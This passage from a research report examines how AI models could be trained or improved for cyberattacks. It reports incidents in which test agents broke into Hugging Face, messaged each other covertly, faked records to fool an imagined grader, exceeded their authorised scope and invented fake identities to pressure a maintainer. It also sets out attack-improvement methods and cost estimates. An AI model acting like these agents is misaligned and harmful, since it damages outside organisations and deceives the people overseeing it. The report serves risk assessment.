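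The researchers ran the same tests on the model from before this training, and it never made an unauthorised attack. This comparison is the best evidence so far that rewarding cheating can by itself produce a model that breaks into systems. But it comes from one model in simulations, and Anthropic had picked the training environments because they were easy to cheat.

Hacker-Opus also behaved well when there was no clear grader and no way to earn a high score by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. Its goal, in the sense used here, seems to have been a high score on the current task, and break-ins were a way to get one. A criminal group that accidentally trained a model like this might not get the behaviour it wanted, because breaking into a real company doesn't earn a score.

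### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can build working exploits. Each task gives the model a program with a flaw, and the model has to obtain a hidden string using only that flaw. OpenAI had turned off its classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone with no internet access.

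Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI later reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The agents weren't supposed to be able to talk to each other. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages in an internal software store the agents shared, and asked for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them access to over a thousand transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report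 before publication.

There had been warnings. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes in the same store since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The store crashed on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to generate the hidden string for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to fool such a grader, although OpenAI wasn't using one.

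The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 of the 1,200 eventually took part. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on the 13th and disclosed the break-in on the 16th. OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until the 20th.

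About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. As Wijk and colleagues understood it, the research model had not had its refusals trained away, and OpenAI had not built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

Accounts of the motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The reasoning showed interest in the grader in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' work in 89. The grader was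 the primary motive for around 60% and solutions for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications carefully. In both accounts, the agents broke into a company without being told to, in order to pass a test.

The agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." One declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, calling it social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. None tried to alert a human. They tried hard to deceive the automated grader they had imagined, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained faked records. But the agents' reasoning rarely mentioned hiding from people.

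Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt, which is hard to explain as the single-minded pursuit of a task. According to OpenAI, training the model to collaborate through an official tool had led it to collaborate wherever it could, and training had then rewarded this.

Of the kinds of goal above, the attack looks most like a trained disposition to keep going and use whatever tools are available. It wasn't obedience, because the instructions allowed the agents to use only one flaw in one program. It also went against the operator's wishes, though more in its methods than in its aim, since OpenAI wanted the agents to pass.

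### Other tests that went wrong

A few weeks later, AISI had a smaller incident with a very different setup. It ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for 122 runs, with classifiers off and internet access deliberately left on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

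The 19 actions aren't independent cases, because most of them belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. In the worst sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The setup explains part of this. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe there was no solution within the permitted scope. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed several systems as out of scope but didn't specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. Yet in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

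Anthropic found four more incidents in its own records, the earliest from January 2026. In each, the prompt said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, and a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models involved reacted in noticeably different ways:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that everything was simulated.
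- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target.
- An internal research model stopped attacking when it realised that its target was real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried eight times to quit, CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports, and when a fault prevented this it broke into someone else's machine.

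Anthropic disclosed the first three of these cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It described them as closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to think they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation and blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" instead. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four cases. METR agreed to investigate them independently.

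Newer models may be better behaved, but the evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's simulated version of a faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. OpenAI claimed a bigger improvement, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Socket, a software security company, objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities.

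A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on, so an attacker would target the people who maintain it. Astra's attempts and OpenAI's figure of zero could be consistent if they come from different tests. Astra is also much more skilled than Sol, so it could overstep less often and still do more damage each time.

### Does the difference matter?

Malicious training may seem unnecessary if general models will break into a company without being asked. Hugging Face would have been no worse off if a criminal had trained the agents. The incident also provides some evidence that cyber ranges don't, because the target was a live company with its own security measures.

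But every model in these incidents was taking a security test with its classifiers off, and had been told to attack some target. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Anthropic thinks it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

The incidents are also weaker evidence about models "without malicious training" than they first appear. Training had repeatedly rewarded OpenAI's research model for getting around barriers, and Hacker-Opus shows that rewards for cheating can be enough to produce attacks. The relevant difference is what training rewarded, regardless of what the trainer intended. By that standard, some general models are already a little like purpose-trained attackers.

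For the criminal group, the remaining difference is mostly control. The group needs a system that attacks whichever company it names, whenever it asks. OpenAI's agents picked their own target for a mistaken reason and found nothing that helped them pass. Training on break-ins might give the group a more dependable system, but it could also produce a model that is willing to attack the group's own machines, since OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure.

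## What does specialised training add, and who could afford it?

Making a model more willing to attack is much cheaper than making it better at attacking. Published studies have repeatedly shown that anyone with a model's weights can undo its safety training, which AISI calls "often easily reversible". Training a model for other purposes can also weaken its safeguards. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) trained seven open-weight models on security material, some of it malicious, and all seven became easier to manipulate. It's unclear whether the models also became better at hacking, because the study measured this with a knowledge quiz, and a model can know a lot about hacking without being good at it.

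The newest open-weight models rarely refuse security tasks, so specialised training has few refusals left to remove. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 stages of security tasks. Of the three open-weight models, GLM 5.3 never refused, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten times. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to trigger or exploit a flaw, including 157 lower-risk requests.

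The criminal group in the hypothetical case can therefore download a free model that doesn't refuse to help with attacks. It would pay for training only to make the model better at them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

The most direct test of whether training makes a model more capable comes from OpenAI. In August 2025, as the company prepared to release its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

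The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning experts, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could train it a good deal further. The researchers then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's training software, which is probably better than anything a criminal group has.

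One round of training brought the model's refusals close to zero without much loss of general ability. To make it better at hacking, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag tasks from high-school, university and ungraded competitions. The model had a terminal, security tools and a web browser, and the researchers blocked websites that gave away solutions. They held back the professional-level tasks and five small cyber ranges for the final test. They rated four of the ranges easy and one medium.

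On the professional tasks, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, a general model that OpenAI had released that April. On the ranges, all the models, including o3, scored 0% unless the researchers gave them hints. Because those scores were identical, they are almost no evidence about the effect of the training, and the professional tasks matter more.

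Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on biology, where its scores rose substantially, mostly because it stopped refusing and could look things up online. Neither change helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the cyber tests. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools, gave up on promising approaches and guessed at answers. The researchers concluded that it was limited by its general skill as an agent, not by its knowledge of hacking. Since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in that skill, a few hundred more puzzles made little difference. They also tried teaching it from a stronger model's successes and having it choose the best of several next steps, but no method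 added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also let a mediocre model keep trying. To estimate how many tries gpt-oss would need, the researchers fitted this curve to its scores:

*share of tasks solved within k tries* = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one try, and *α* accounts for a model's tendency to repeat similar failures. If *α* were 1, every try would be independent, whereas at 0.5 a hundred tries would be worth only ten independent ones. The fitted curve gives 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional tasks, but this is an extrapolation, so the figure is best read as a rough estimate. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers can try hundreds of times, but hundreds of failed attempts on a company's live systems would probably give the attacker away.

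The study tested specialised training too narrowly to show that it never works. The training set was small and, though strong on cryptography puzzles, had no real zero-days. The scaffold was basic, and the researchers specialised only one model. OpenAI was also deciding whether to release gpt-oss, and a weak result made release easier to justify. Still, OpenAI failed to get a clear gain despite having better tools and more experience than almost anyone else who might try this.

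A bigger problem is the study's age. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test of a 2026 open-weight model, and the result might well be different now. If gpt-oss didn't benefit from the security training because it used tools poorly, a newer model that uses them well could benefit more from the same training.

### Small models gain more

Other researchers have had larger gains, usually with weaker models. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, to imitate 486 successful CTF attempts by other models. The largest model's average score across three sets of CTF tasks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model then about six months old, scored 39.0%.

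An earlier project had trained the same Qwen3 model on 9,464 examples, almost twenty times as many, and reached 33.4%. Its paper, *Cyber-Zero* (2025), identifies weak general agent skills and a shortage of good training data as the two things holding open models back. The first matches OpenAI's diagnosis. The second suggests that Wallace and colleagues might have done better with more data, though it's hard to say how much.

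The best evidence for specialised training comes from a study of a much narrower skill, privilege escalation, in which the model starts with an ordinary account on a Linux machine and has to become its administrator. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Qwen3 to imitate a larger general model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and then used reinforcement learning on program-generated practice machines. The verifier was a secret that only an administrator can read. The researchers then tested the trained model and several general models ten times on each of 12 new scenarios. They counted one call to the model, plus any commands it issued, as a *round*.

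| Model | Training for this task | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 40.8% | $0.0041 |
| Qwen3 4B | Imitation | 79.2% | $0.0027 |
| Qwen3 4B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 93.3% | $0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 80.8% | about $0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 99.2% | $0.0047 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 100% | $0.18 |

The specialist beat Gemma 4 31B, a newer general model nearly eight times its size, but lost to Opus 4.7 and to DeepSeek V4 Flash, the general model it had learned from. However, it succeeded within five rounds 78.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for Opus 4.7. That speed could matter in a real network, because an attacker who needs fewer commands has fewer chances to set off an alarm.

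Training also made the model cheap to run, but how much this saves depends on which model it replaces. The final training runs cost about $121. The researchers calculate that the specialist recovers this after roughly 700 successes if it replaces Opus 4.7. By the same arithmetic, it needs about 47,000 if it replaces DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is also an open-weight model. The specialist's main advantage over DeepSeek is that it is smaller. Its weights take up 8 GB instead of about 160 GB, so it fits on a single consumer graphics card. Most attackers can rent a bigger machine, but a small specialist would be valuable in a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, which has to carry its model with it.

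The gains didn't carry over to a new kind of problem. The researchers had left one family of weaknesses out of the training, those that allow escape from a container (a sealed-off compartment for running software). The specialist solved that scenario in 2 of 10 runs, while Gemma 4 31B, without any special training, solved it in all 10. The specialist succeeded every time on new examples of the families it had practised.

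More practice also stopped helping early. As the reinforcement learning went on, the model kept succeeding on its training machines but succeeded less often on unfamiliar ones, so the researchers chose a version from less than a third of the way through. When they added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, the model often tried familiar exploits before it had any evidence that they would work on the machine. The hypothetical group would face the same problem with its imitation companies, because a model that has attacked the same few hundred networks thousands of times may mostly learn those networks rather than skills that work on others.

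A broader review, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), describes similar results from other teams. One fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on penetration-testing examples and more than doubled its score on the AutoPenBench benchmark, to 72.72%. Another trained a small specialised model that beat Llama 3 70B, a model ten times its size, at reasoning about penetration tests. But Llama 3 dates from 2024 and newer general models are free to download, so beating it is a minor achievement.

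The strongest claim for a general-purpose hacking specialist comes from a small independent team. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's best model scored 63.24% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are the team's own figures, from a preprint.

So specialised models can beat general models that are old, small or short of time, but none of these studies shows one beating the best general model of its day on overall success. *ExploitGym* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on the harder task of turning a flaw into a working attack, and the strongest were also general models. Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120.

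### A better model to start from

General models are also becoming harder to distinguish from specialised ones. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of general open-weight models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning on real software flaws, in which the model must find an input that triggers a particular bug. The report presents this training as a foundation for exploit development and privilege escalation. Anyone who downloads the model gets some offensive training free, and a group that adds more of the same may find, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, that the easy gains have already been made.

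Starting with a better model may therefore help more than extra training. In July 2026 AISI compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released that June, did about as well on short security tasks as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On cyber ranges it was closer to Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, matched it on the short tasks but did worse on the ranges. For most of 2025, open models had been 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

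AISI warned that this didn't mean open-weight models would soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The first sign came soon after, when UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 had got to step 11. Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it.

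That is a gain of six steps between two open-weight models released about a month apart, and an attacker could have had it by waiting to download the newer one. The comparison with specialised training is loose, because nobody has reported how many steps a specialised model would gain on the same range. But the general model improved on a long, multi-step attack, the kind of attack on which gpt-oss and its specialised versions made no progress.

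Kimi K3 was still well short of the best closed models, which averaged 28.5 steps. The gap was wider in exploit development. On ExploitBench, UK AISI and CAISI counted how often each model achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The leading closed models did this in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

Training can be worthwhile for a group that can't get past a closed model's refusals even if the result is weaker than that model, as long as it beats the best open-weight model available. Open-weight models keep improving, so a group that spends six months training GLM-5.2 has to compare the result with whatever it could download at the end of those six months. Its trained weights may be obsolete by then, but it can reuse its imitation companies and verifiers to train the newer model. A group that expects to keep operating might reasonably invest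 in good imitation companies and treat each trained model as disposable.

The evaluators tested these open-weight models more or less as released. AISI says it didn't try to get the most out of them and probably underestimated them slightly. A specialist version of Kimi K3 could be much better at attacking than the original or barely different, and no published test shows which.

### Who could build one?

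The $121 that Normann and colleagues spent on their final training runs is misleadingly low because it excludes salaries and earlier experiments, and covers training for only one stage of an intrusion. Training on whole intrusions would cost more because each attempt is much longer.

The reinforcement learning took about 24,000 attempts to produce the version they kept. AISI puts a full-length run on a cyber range at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 24,000 runs would cost about $1.1 million with GLM-5.2 and $29,000 with DeepSeek. This estimate is crude because it uses prices charged to customers and ignores the cost of changing the weights. Reinforcement learning also needs successes to reward, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* identifies their rarity in realistic settings as the main obstacle to training. DeepSeek V4-Pro is cheaper, but it didn't get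 as far on the range as GLM-5.2, so it would have less to learn from.

States could easily afford either amount. A million dollars is a tenth of what a level 4 operation on RAND's scale can spend, and a state could use the same model in many operations. State agencies already employ hackers, and some states have AI laboratories that could lend engineers. The agencies also have records of their own past intrusions, including the failures, and detailed knowledge of the networks they want to enter, so they can build more realistic practice targets than an outsider could.

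States may value secrecy even more than extra skill. An attacker who uses a closed model reveals the operation, as it happens, to a company that can monitor it and ban them. Running an open-weight model on a private server avoids this, with or without special training. Some states also want money, and North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

Contractors who hack for governments have some of the same advantages on a smaller scale, and they are less closely supervised. Members of APT41, a Chinese group that spied for the state, also attacked video game companies for their own profit. If a government paid a contractor like that to train a model, the contractor might also use it outside government work.

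Criminal groups have a clear motive to seek better attacks, but a weaker one to train a model to make them. The largest gangs could probably find the money, but would have more trouble finding people who know both reinforcement learning and intrusion, since those people can earn a great deal legally. They would also have to turn whatever they know about past victims into practice networks with reliable verifiers. They could instead download the next general model and attack companies with poor security. A gang would have more reason to train a specialised model if it wanted a small one for a worm, or if it planned so many attacks that tiny savings on each one added up.

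A group might not have to train a model itself. Normann and colleagues released their trained model and code for other researchers, and Zhuo and colleagues promised to release their source code and the software that prepares their training data. The team behind *Feyospace-v1* had only seven people. If their results hold up, a group wouldn't need a large laboratory to produce a competent specialist model, though it would need people with unusual skills.

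Security companies are probably the most likely to build a specialised model, because they can do it openly. They employ penetration testers, have permission to attack their clients' systems, and can sell a model that finds weaknesses before a criminal does. A client might prefer a specialised model that runs on its own machines, so that it doesn't have to send sensitive data to an outside AI company. Normann and colleagues give this as a reason for their work.

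Legitimate tools tend to reach criminals eventually. Attackers have repeatedly abused Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security teams use to imitate intruders, and the FBI's warning about ARTEX concerned the same kind of misuse. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believe that powerful offensive AI can be limited to benign users. If someone stole the weights of a security company's specialist model, the company could cancel accounts and change passwords but could not switch off the stolen copy.

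## How could it learn from failed attacks?

An AI can learn by trial and error only if it finds out which trials worked. In many fields a person has to judge that, which is slow and expensive. An attacker usually finds out at once, for example by seeing whether a stolen password opens the account.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that security is unusually well suited to AI systems that improve through practice, because the result of an attempted break-in shows whether it worked. The attacker doesn't have to build a separate verifier, and the profits can pay for a great many attempts. Ransomware victims alone lose an estimated billion dollars or more every year.

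So far, AI agents have improved themselves mostly in programming, but *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that security has better verifiers (checks of whether an attempt succeeded). Someone has to write a set of tests to check a program, and a faulty program can still pass them all. An attack needs only one check, such as whether the attacker now has an administrator's rights. Capture-the-flag puzzles (CTFs) are even more convenient, because researchers can give many agents the same puzzle and the same flag check under identical conditions, as *AgentLSD* (2026) notes.

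The verifier only works if the attacker carries out the attack. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which its engineers had AI models look for weaknesses in AISI's own research platform. Models that only read the source code reported the most "high" and "critical" flaws, but many of these were less serious than the model claimed or impossible to exploit. The most experienced engineers spent a lot of time sorting them. Agents that tried to break in gave much clearer results.

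Staying hidden has no built-in verifier. An attacker knows when it has got into a network, but may not learn for days that the security team has spotted it. Real attacks therefore give the poorest feedback on evasion, a skill at which GPT-6 Astra barely beat its predecessor. A practice network can provide some of the missing feedback, but only about the defences its builders thought to include.

### Live organisations don't reset

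A free verifier is most useful to an attacker who can keep trying. Wei and colleagues call a target *non-stateful* if the attacker can reset it or has many identical copies of it. A *stateful* target keeps the effects of the attacker's earlier actions, as when a login page locks an account after a few wrong passwords.

A live organisation is mostly stateful, meaning that one attack attempt can change the conditions for the next. Wei and colleagues conclude that an attacker facing such a target has to learn as much as possible on something else beforehand, and then succeed in one attempt.

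An attacker would probably get more than one attempt, because organisations often miss failed attacks. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one detected their repeated attempts to use credentials. An attacker might have been able to try many times without being detected at a company with only the basic system.

A defended network can also change during an attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 against simulated networks with and without AI defenders. On an undefended network of six machines, the agent captured all six flags in about half an hour. When one defender guarded a single web server, the agent used the same weakness on a second server and still captured four flags. When a defender controlled every machine, the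 agent captured none in an hour.

That last result exaggerates what a real company could do. On a larger network, the defenders kept the attacker out by making every server unreachable, which would have shut out the company's staff too. Several of the researchers also work for a security company that made one of the defending models. But the test shows how quickly an attacker's knowledge of a network can go out of date.

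An attacker can avoid some of this by practising on a copy. AISI ran its exercise on a separate copy of its platform with the same defences as the live one, and the weaknesses the models found applied to both. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. AISI could make such a good copy because it owned the original. The route depended on a mistake in AISI's cloud configuration, and an outsider building an imitation would probably not have reproduced it.

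Organisations can also be rough copies of one another. If a thousand hospitals run the same software, an attacker who fails at one can try the next, and so gets far more attempts than any single hospital would allow. The copies aren't exact, though. And if one hospital reports the attack, all the others may patch the flaw.

### Five ways to improve an agent

Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacking agent could improve using only the verifier, with no stronger model to imitate and no human hints. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming, with an existing CTF scaffold. Most of the experiments drew on 100 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The researchers discarded 10 that the agent could not have solved, for instance because they needed a server that no longer existed. They used 54 of the rest for development and 36 for testing.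 Before any improvement, the agent solved an average of 58% of the test puzzles in one attempt of up to 20 rounds.

The simplest improvement was to let the agent start again after a failure, with no memory of the previous attempt. The researchers also let each attempt run for more rounds of commands. Both changes raised the success rate, but with diminishing returns, and adding rounds stopped helping at about 40. The agent often got stuck repeating one command, and a long record of past commands could fill the model's working memory.

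After each failure, the agent's own model read the record of the attempt and revised the instructions for the next one. This solved more puzzles than retrying with the same instructions, and took only one extra call to the model per attempt.

The remaining changes happen before the agent meets its target. In *self-training*, the agent went through the 54 development puzzles once, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on its 33 successful runs. They also tried having the model revise the scaffold. It repeatedly proposed new workflows (how the agent plans, uses tools and reaches an answer) and saw how each one scored on the development puzzles. The best workflow beat the original, but scores varied a lot from one version to the next. A single overall score gives little indication of which change helped.

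| Improvement | Changes the weights? | Needs a resettable target? |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | No | Yes |
| Longer attempts | No | No, but the agent can't undo its mistakes on a live target |
| Revised instructions after failure | No | Yes |
| Training on its own successes | Yes | For practice, but not for the real attack |
| Revised scaffold | No | For practice, but not for the real attack |

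Self-training is the only one of the five that changes the weights, and the researchers trained only on successful runs. Reinforcement learning can also use failures, by making the actions that led to them less likely, but it needs some successes for comparison.

After five passes through the 33 successes, the model beat the original on test puzzles it had not seen in training, so it had learned something general. After ten passes, it was more likely to solve a development puzzle on its first try, but its attempts had become more alike, so making many attempts helped less. A criminal group would therefore have to choose between a model that does well on its first try and one that tries more varied approaches. Against a live company, the group might prefer the first.

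The researchers then compared the methods on a fixed budget of eight hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. The eight hours cost less than $36 and allowed 33 plain attempts at each puzzle, 15 attempts with revised instructions, or about three attempts after self-training. Revising the instructions worked best, raising the agent's success rate from 58% of the puzzles to over 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

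This is a striking gain for $36, but it partly comes from comparing one attempt with many. The 58% is the agent's success rate on a single try, whereas the improved agent got credit for a puzzle if any of its attempts worked. An attacker might get only one attempt against a live company. Wei and colleagues found that the gains were largest on targets that could be reset between attempts.

The study is also old by the standards of the field. Its puzzles were meant for high-school students, and a leading model from 2026 would probably solve nearly all of them on its first try. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much a current model could gain. The comparison between methods may hold up better, and in more recent research on harder tasks, revising an agent after a failure was also more effective than running it again.

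### How much are more tries worth?

Researchers usually measure the value of extra tries with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, averaged over all the tasks in a test. The 58% above is a pass@1 score. To estimate pass@k for one task, they run the agent more than *k* times and calculate:

*pass@k* = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *c* is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked at random are all failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs. There are 66 ways to choose two runs, and 36 of them contain only failures. So pass@2 is 1 − 36/66, or about 45%, compared with 25% for a single try.

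If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, a hypothetical attack that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Now suppose that each failure has a 20% chance of ending the campaign, perhaps because the company notices and locks the attacker out. Call this chance *d*. On any try, the attacker succeeds 5% of the time, fails and gets caught 19% of the time, and fails but can continue 76% of the time. After a failure that nobody notices, the attacker is back where it started, so the chance of ever succeeding is:

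*eventual success* = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

With these numbers, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.05 ÷ 0.24, or 21%, even with unlimited time and money. The campaign lasts only about four attempts on average, so the attacker has very few failures to learn from.

Skill and stealth contribute about equally in this example. Doubling the chance that each try succeeds raises the chance of eventually succeeding to 36%, while halving the chance that a failure ends the campaign raises it to 34%. If evasion is improving more slowly than break-in skill, better models will still succeed more often against a company that watches for attacks, but the gain will be smaller than expected from their scores on puzzles that can be reset.

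Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't. A model tends to repeat its own mistakes, which is why Wallace and colleagues needed an extra term in the curve behind their estimate of 367 tries. The target also has fixed properties that the attacker can't see. The 5% success rate could mean that one company in twenty falls to the attack every time and the other nineteen never do. Twenty tries at a single company would then have only a 5% chance of succeeding, while one try at each of twenty randomly chosen companies would have a 64% chance of at least one success. In that case, an attacker who doesn't care which company it compromises would do better to move on after the first failure.

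Attempts can also affect one another. The target may have changed since the last attempt, or the attacker may have learned something from it. Even in a laboratory, researchers have to work to keep attempts separate. In *STRIATUM-CTF*, Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026) had to restart a few runs because the CTF agent they were studying had read files left by an earlier run.

Plain retries can stop helping much after a few tries. Fan and colleagues ran a simple agent with four open-weight models on CTFs, penetration tests and known software flaws. Going from 4 tries to 16 added only 1.4 percentage points to its success rate, so it still failed most of the tasks it hadn't solved in the first 4. Retrying can still help a lot on a task that a model solves some of the time. A version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's Cooling Tower range in 3 of 10 runs. If its true success rate was 30%,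 five independent runs would have an 83% chance of at least one success.

### What does a failure teach?

An attacker can learn from a free verifier that an attack failed, but not why. Fan and colleagues point out that after a failed exploit, the target may drop the connection or not respond at all. The company might have patched the flaw, a filter might have blocked the attack, or the agent might have made a typing error.

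A skilled attacker can learn more from this silence than a clumsy one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all companies have a certain flaw. A skilled agent succeeds 90% of the time when the flaw is there. If it fails, the chance that the company has the flaw drops from 50% to 9%, so the agent can be fairly confident in trying something else. A clumsy agent succeeds only 30% of the time when the flaw is there. If it fails, the chance is still 41%, so it has learned very little about the company.

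*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* cites a finding that about 20% of failures came from errors in calling tools, which have nothing to do with the target. These should be the easiest failures to learn from, because the agent often gets an error message and will use the same tools against the next company. They should also become rarer as general models improve at using tools, which limits how much the agent can gain from learning to avoid them.

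Fan and colleagues' CyberEvolver tries to work out why each attack failed. A model summarises the record, lists what the attempt established and suggests possible explanations for the failure. The system then changes the agent's scaffold to address them. It creates several versions of the agent and continues with the ones that seem to have got furthest, so that one wrong diagnosis doesn't spoil every later attempt. The weights don't change, so this is runtime improvement.

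With at most 16 attempts per target, CyberEvolver had an average success rate 13.6 percentage points higher than the simple agent had with 16 plain tries. It did better with all four models on every set of tasks, while processing 17.5% less text. It solved one puzzle that only 4.1% of the 1,096 teams in a university competition had solved. The original agent had spent its whole attempt at that puzzle on an approach that could not work. Three generations later, a revised agent found the right approach and finished in 18 steps.

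This is good evidence that an agent can learn from failure when it can keep attacking the same target. A company that locked out the attacker after its fourth attempt would have ended the process early. The diagnoses are also a model's guesses about what went wrong, and may be worse when defenders are trying to mislead it. Fan and colleagues didn't test the system on live organisations or study whether an agent that had adapted to one target did better on the next.

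### Do lessons carry over to another organisation?

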